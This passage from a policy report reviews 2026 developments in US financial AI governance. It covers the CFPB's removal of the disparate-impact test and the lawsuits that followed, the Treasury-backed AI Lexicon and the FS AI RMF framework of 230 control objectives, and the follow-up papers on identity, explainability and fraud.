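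The CFPB then reversed its position on disparate impact. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Under that test, a lender whose policy had a disparate impact could defend it by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB published the rule on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July.

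This matters for AI because a model can disadvantage one group through data that correlates with race, such as local education levels, even if the lender never gives it applicants' race. Intent is very difficult to prove in such cases. The effects test was also the main legal basis for expecting lenders to search for less discriminatory models, as the CFPB had urged in a 2024 letter that it has since marked as archived.

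There is a serious legal argument for the rule. The CFPB now holds that the lending statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that the statute lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims, and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the agency. The lawyer Alan Kaplinsky (2026), in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, called the rule "thoughtful and disciplined". But the agency had little evidence on whether consumers are better off without the disparate-impact test. A critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* said the CFPB had acknowledged that, in many cases, it lacked the data to quantify benefits and costs. The agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch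 Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) sued on 27 May, arguing that the rule undoes five decades of protection that administrations of both parties had enforced. Its co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test for discrimination and therefore have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, so it remains in force. Written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins.

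Two more organisations, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, filed a second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. One of the groups representing them is the National Consumer Law Center, which signed the coalition letter to Treasury in 2024. Its director of racial justice advocacy, Odette Williamson, said discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

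These changes weaken the banks' 2024 argument that existing law was enough. Fair lending law, one of their main examples, still applies to every technology, but the CFPB now reads it much more narrowly.

### State law

The narrower federal rule also makes the dispute over state law more important. ABA had asked Congress to override state requirements on AI, while Consumer Reports cited Colorado's AI law as an example of the notices, explanations and appeals it wanted everywhere. Treasury reported that state legislators had introduced at least 191 AI bills in 2023, 14 of which became law, and that respondents broadly agreed conflicting state laws could cause problems. But it described many of them as favouring a federal framework that "worked together with state legislation", which falls well short of overriding it. None of Treasury's five recommendations asked Congress to override state law.

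New Jersey has since adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits. The same objection could apply to searches for less discriminatory models, since a lender must compare results by race to know which model is fairer. The obvious reply is that the chosen model does not use an applicant's race and applies the same criteria to everyone.

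## The shared AI lexicon and the tools published in 2026

Colorado's law, the advocates' proposed safeguards and the banks' complaints about suppliers all assume that people know which systems count as AI. The firms that Treasury interviewed in 2023 did not agree on that, but Treasury reported that they all saw a need for a shared vocabulary in finance. A shared vocabulary and a risk framework came out in February 2026, and four more papers followed in March.

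### What counts as AI

Because of this disagreement, suppliers described their products, especially generative ones, in ways that did not match how banks understood them to work, so banks could not be sure what they were buying. One firm avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and used "augmented intelligence" instead. Early in its March 2024 report, Treasury wrote that the firm wanted to stress that people must make the final decision. Later in the report, it wrote that the term shifts responsibility to the user. Keeping people in charge is a safeguard, but shifting responsibility to them could also serve as an excuse when the system is wrong.

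Treasury also criticised "hallucination", the usual word for false output from generative AI. It argued that the word could lead people to trust the system too much, because it implies that the system intends some meaning when it is only producing statistically likely text. For the same reason, one firm spoke of a "prompt" and a "response" instead of a question and an answer. The criticism is reasonable, but it had little effect. The industry paper in the annex to the same report uses "hallucinations", and so does ABA's August 2024 letter.

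As a stopgap, Treasury printed a glossary of 23 terms based on NIST documents. It defines "firewall" and "community bank" but not "artificial intelligence", which the report's introduction defines, or "machine learning". The glossary also sets a stricter test for explainability than the main text. In the main text, a system is explainable if it can consistently give a rationale for its output. The glossary, following NIST, adds that the explanation must be understandable to users and correctly reflect how the system reached the result. A lender that explains a complex model with an after-the-fact estimate might meet the main text's definition but not the glossary's.

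Treasury took its definition of AI from a federal statute. It covers a "machine-based system" that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The American Bankers Association (ABA) told Treasury in 2024 that its members generally accepted this wording, though some preferred the OECD's, which also mentions "content" and so fits generative AI more easily. The ABA wanted NIST and the bank regulators to write a single definition for all the agencies, mainly for supervision, because differing definitions confuse banks. The Bank Policy Institute accepted the statutory definition but argued that not everything it covers should be regulated.

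Ordinary credit scoring shows why BPI worried. Banks have used it for decades, and it probably counts as AI under the statute. Suppose a lender's software fits a standard statistical formula to the records of 10,000 old loans, weighing income, existing debt and missed payments. The formula gives a new applicant an 8% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 6%. As the statute requires, the system runs on a machine, people set its objective, and its prediction decides whether somebody gets a loan. The system must also turn its inputs into a model "through analysis in an automated manner", and the software did this by calculating the weights. The case would be weaker if loan officers had chosen the weights themselves. The statute also requires the system to "perceive" an environment, which a formula arguably doesn't do, but a neural network reading the same application form perceives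 no more. In its request for information, Treasury read the definition to include tools that produce statistical relationships and forecasts.

Whether the score is called AI matters little today, because lending law and the guidance on model risk apply to it either way. But if Congress required independent testing of all AI used in lending, as the consumer coalition wanted, a small bank's old scorecard would need testing too under a broad definition. A narrower definition would let a lender avoid testing by choosing a simple formula, leaving applicants without that protection. Rules based on the activity avoid both problems, but the supplier disclosures that ABA wanted would still need a definition of AI.

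### From the 2024 meetings to the AIEOG

On 18 February 2026 Treasury announced that the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group (AIEOG) had finished its work. The group was a partnership between the FSSCC, the industry's council, and the FBIIC, its counterpart for regulators. It brought together federal and state regulators and senior executives, including William Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC.

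The group's origin is less clear. According to Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026), it came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that ABA and the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, had spent 18 months leading the AIEOG's identity project. That project ended in early 2026, so it must have begun before the plan, in 2024, under President Biden.

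That fits the joint effort Treasury and the industry announced at ABA's headquarters in April 2024. The same two councils took part, and by August 2024 they were already developing projects on identity, authentication and deepfakes. The AIEOG was probably this effort under a new or more formal name, though the overlap in people and subjects does not prove that the two were formally one body.

Treasury credited the new administration with the work. Neither *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* nor *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, issued a day later, mentions the March 2024 report. Both present the work as support for the Action Plan. The omission is unsurprising, since President Trump had revoked the order behind the 2024 report, but it obscures that the lexicon and the financial version of the NIST framework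 were both on Treasury's 2024 list.

### The AI Lexicon

The AIEOG published the AI Lexicon on 19 February 2026. It defines AI concepts, capabilities and categories of risk, so that a bank's lawyers, programmers and managers can understand each other and their regulators. The drafters took definitions from academic publications, government documents and existing standards, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. Reusing existing definitions makes sense because new ones written only for banks would have given their suppliers another vocabulary to learn.

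The Lexicon is optional, and American Banker reported that regulators will not use it to interpret rules or contracts. A bank may still find it useful in drafting a contract, and ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026) lists contract negotiation among the Lexicon's intended uses. But the bank would have to write its definitions into the contract or persuade the supplier to incorporate the Lexicon by reference.

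The Lexicon only partly meets ABA's 2024 request for an interagency definition that could guide policy and supervision. Regulators took part through the FBIIC, which has 18 federal and state members, but examiners have no duty to follow the Lexicon's definition.

A definition with more practical weight may have come in April 2026, when U.S. bank regulators revised their guidance on model risk. They excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Response to Consultation* by Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. A bank now has to decide whether a product is generative or agentic before it knows whether the revised guidance covers it. That will be awkward for products that combine a conventional fraud score with a language model that writes up the case. The exclusion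 also leaves ABA's main question of 2024, how to validate a generative model, without an answer from the regulators.

### A framework with 230 control objectives

The second release of 19 February, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), partly fills that gap. NIST's framework, from January 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. They cover, roughly, who is responsible for AI, where a firm uses it, how well it works and what the firm does about the risks. Banks wanted something more specific, and the FSSCC's paper of February 2024 had described a growing consensus for mapping the various AI frameworks together, possibly in a version for finance.

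The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, co-wrote the new framework. According to Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, 100 institutions collaborated on it. The framework divides NIST's functions into 230 control objectives, such as keeping a central inventory of the firm's AI systems. Others concern the quality and origin of data, human oversight and the ability to shut down a system that behaves inconsistently. KPMG says the framework also draws on existing standards, including the EU's AI Act and the 2011 U.S. guidance on model risk.

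It has four parts: a questionnaire, a matrix of risks and controls, a user guidebook and a reference guide. A small bank that buys a fraud model from its core provider and lets staff draft letters with a chatbot might use them like this:

1. It answers the questionnaire, which places it at a stage of AI adoption.
2. It goes to the matrix and picks out the control objectives for that stage, leaving the rest until its use of AI grows.
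3. It compares those objectives with what it already does, using the guidebook for the method and the reference guide for individual objectives.
4. It deals with the gaps, perhaps by adding the chatbot to its inventory and asking the core provider what data the fraud model was trained on.

The staging is the most useful feature for small banks, since few of them could work through 230 objectives at once. One weakness is that a bank may use very little AI and still use it for something risky, such as refusing loans. Better Markets raised this problem about the FSB's set of practices, which is also voluntary, and argued that the risk of a particular use should set the minimum level of oversight, whatever the institution's size. A bank using the FS AI RMF would be wise to apply the same rule and look beyond the objectives for its stage when one use could do serious harm.

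The fourth step may also fail, because the framework's section on third-party risk calls for checks on suppliers' data practices but cannot force a secretive supplier to answer. A standard list of questions might help if thousands of banks used it, because a supplier could prepare one set of answers.

### Identity, explainability and fraud

Treasury had said it would release all six AIEOG resources during February, but only the Lexicon and the framework came out then. On 26 March, ABA Banking Journal reported that the FSSCC had published the other four.

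Two of the papers concern identity, and more than 130 experts contributed to them. The first describes ten tactics that criminals use against banks' identity checks. Biometric Update lists three groups: impersonation with deepfakes, the creation of "synthetic" identities for people who do not exist, and AI agents that carry out attacks for criminals. The agents were still an emerging concern, but ABA's John Carlson expected that threat to grow once agentic AI "really starts to take off". The paper also includes a maturity model, which sets out defences in stages so that a small bank can start with the basics and add to them.

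The companion paper makes 20 recommendations to policymakers and argues that banks cannot fix identity verification alone, for two reasons. First, federal rules govern how banks verify customers, and many banks hesitate to accept mobile driver's licences or passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords) until regulators say that these satisfy the rules. Second, only governments issue authoritative proof of identity, and most of it is still on paper or plastic. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that Treasury has since told Congress it will issue guidance on using digital credentials to identify customers. The Better Identity Coalition, which co-led the work, had lobbied for that guidance, but Treasury itself had warned in March 2024 that AI would weaken voice and video recognition.

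The explainability paper covers generative AI. It sets out steps for getting trustworthy output and calls for more work with regulators and suppliers on how firms can meet the "core objectives of explainability". That is modest progress after two years, but perhaps realistic, because nobody has a general method for explaining why a large language model gave a particular answer. The fraud paper, which ABA co-wrote, describes AI-enabled scams and covers staff and customer education, technical controls and how to respond to a deepfake.

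Treasury named data practices in both of its February announcements, but no separate paper on the subject appeared. The framework's controls on data quality, data origin and suppliers cover part of it. They specify what a bank should find out about a supplier's data, but they include no "nutrition label" for the supplier to fill in.

### Promises and deliveries

The March 2024 report left some steps to bodies other than the AIEOG, and the international work is the best documented. That September, the OECD and FSB (2024) published the findings of a joint roundtable on AI in finance. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which Treasury co-chaired with the Bank of England in 2024, encouraged governments to monitor AI's cyber risks and work with firms and academics. In 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for adopting AI.

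In the United States, Treasury and the Financial Stability Oversight Council started another series of meetings between regulators, banks and technology companies in March 2026 (Collins, 2026, *Treasury Introduces Private-Public Initiative to Advance Secure AI Adoption Across Financial Institutions*). Treasury announced the end of the series on 24 June.

Of the firm promises, the one on fraud data has the weakest record. On 1 April 2025, a year after Treasury undertook to improve how it shares such data, a Flagstar Bank executive told a House subcommittee on ABA's behalf that banks still needed "information only the government can provide". *Testimony of Darrin McLaughlin* (McLaughlin, 2025) explains that a bank that reports a suspicious transaction usually hears nothing more, so it cannot tell whether it is looking for the right things. The testimony does not mention ABA's own fraud-information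 exchange, which was at the pilot stage in 2024, and it is too old to show where either Treasury's effort or ABA's exchange stands now.

| Next step (March 2024) | Delivered by late 2026 | Still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common AI lexicon | AI Lexicon, February 2026 | Any binding definition across agencies |
| 2. Capability gap | Framework and identity paper that small banks can apply in stages | Evidence that the gap has narrowed; results from the proposed talks with core providers |
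| 3. Fraud data divide | Paper on AI-enabled fraud, March 2026 | A shared pool of fraud records; the status of ABA's exchange; results from Treasury's surge team |
| 4. Regulation | Meetings of regulators and firms, March to June 2026 | The promised map of current and expected rules, which is not among the six AIEOG resources |
| 5. NIST framework | FS AI RMF, February 2026, from the AIEOG and the Cyber Risk Institute | The role, if any, of the NIST working group that Treasury had planned |
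| 6. Data supply chains and "nutrition labels" | Controls on data and suppliers within the FS AI RMF | A standard label; a separate paper on data practices |
| 7. Explainability | Paper on generative AI, March 2026 | A method for explaining generative models |
| 8. Human capital | Advice on fraud education | Treasury had promised nothing |
| 9. Digital identity | Two papers, March 2026; Treasury's plan for guidance on digital credentials | Confirmation that the guidance has followed |
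| 10. International coordination | OECD–FSB findings, 2024; G7 statement, 2025; FSB consultation, 2026 | Common rules, which Treasury had not promised |

### Support, and the question of use

The warmest reactions again came from people who had helped with the work. Josh Magri, chief executive of the Cyber Risk Institute, called the framework "an essential resource" for both small and multinational institutions. Demchak said that institutions of every size were "now positioned to harness the full power" of AI, which seems to overstate what a questionnaire and a list of controls can do.

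American Banker also quoted three executives at security companies and noted that the framework included much of what they had asked for. But they commented after Treasury's announcement of 18 February and before the framework came out, so their remarks cannot count as reviews of it. One of them, Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, wanted automatic "circuit breakers" that cut off an AI agent as soon as it crosses a set limit. American Banker thought the framework's shutdown controls met this demand, but they may not, because a bank can have such controls and still depend on somebody noticing when to use them.

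Lawyers mostly discussed how voluntary the tools would remain. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) calls them "soft law" because they create no legal duties but are likely to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract talks, even if no regulator formally adopts them. Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators in particular to look to the framework for best practice while federal oversight is less aggressive. The prediction is plausible because the revised model risk guidance doesn't help examiners judge a bank's chatbot, and the industry has supplied a detailed list of good practices. If only some examiners use the list, small banks could have a new reason for their old complaint that examiners are inconsistent.

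Better Markets worries instead that voluntary practices change too little. It criticized the FSB's proposals as a menu that could validate "whatever an institution was already doing". The same criticism applies to the FS AI RMF, because careless banks can ignore its 230 objectives even if careful banks find them useful.

Which of these fears is closer to the truth depends on how many banks use the framework and what they change as a result. In its February announcements, Treasury set no adoption target and described no plan to measure use. The published commentary from law firms, accountants and consultants explains the framework's contents and how to apply it, but gives no figures on adoption or losses avoided.
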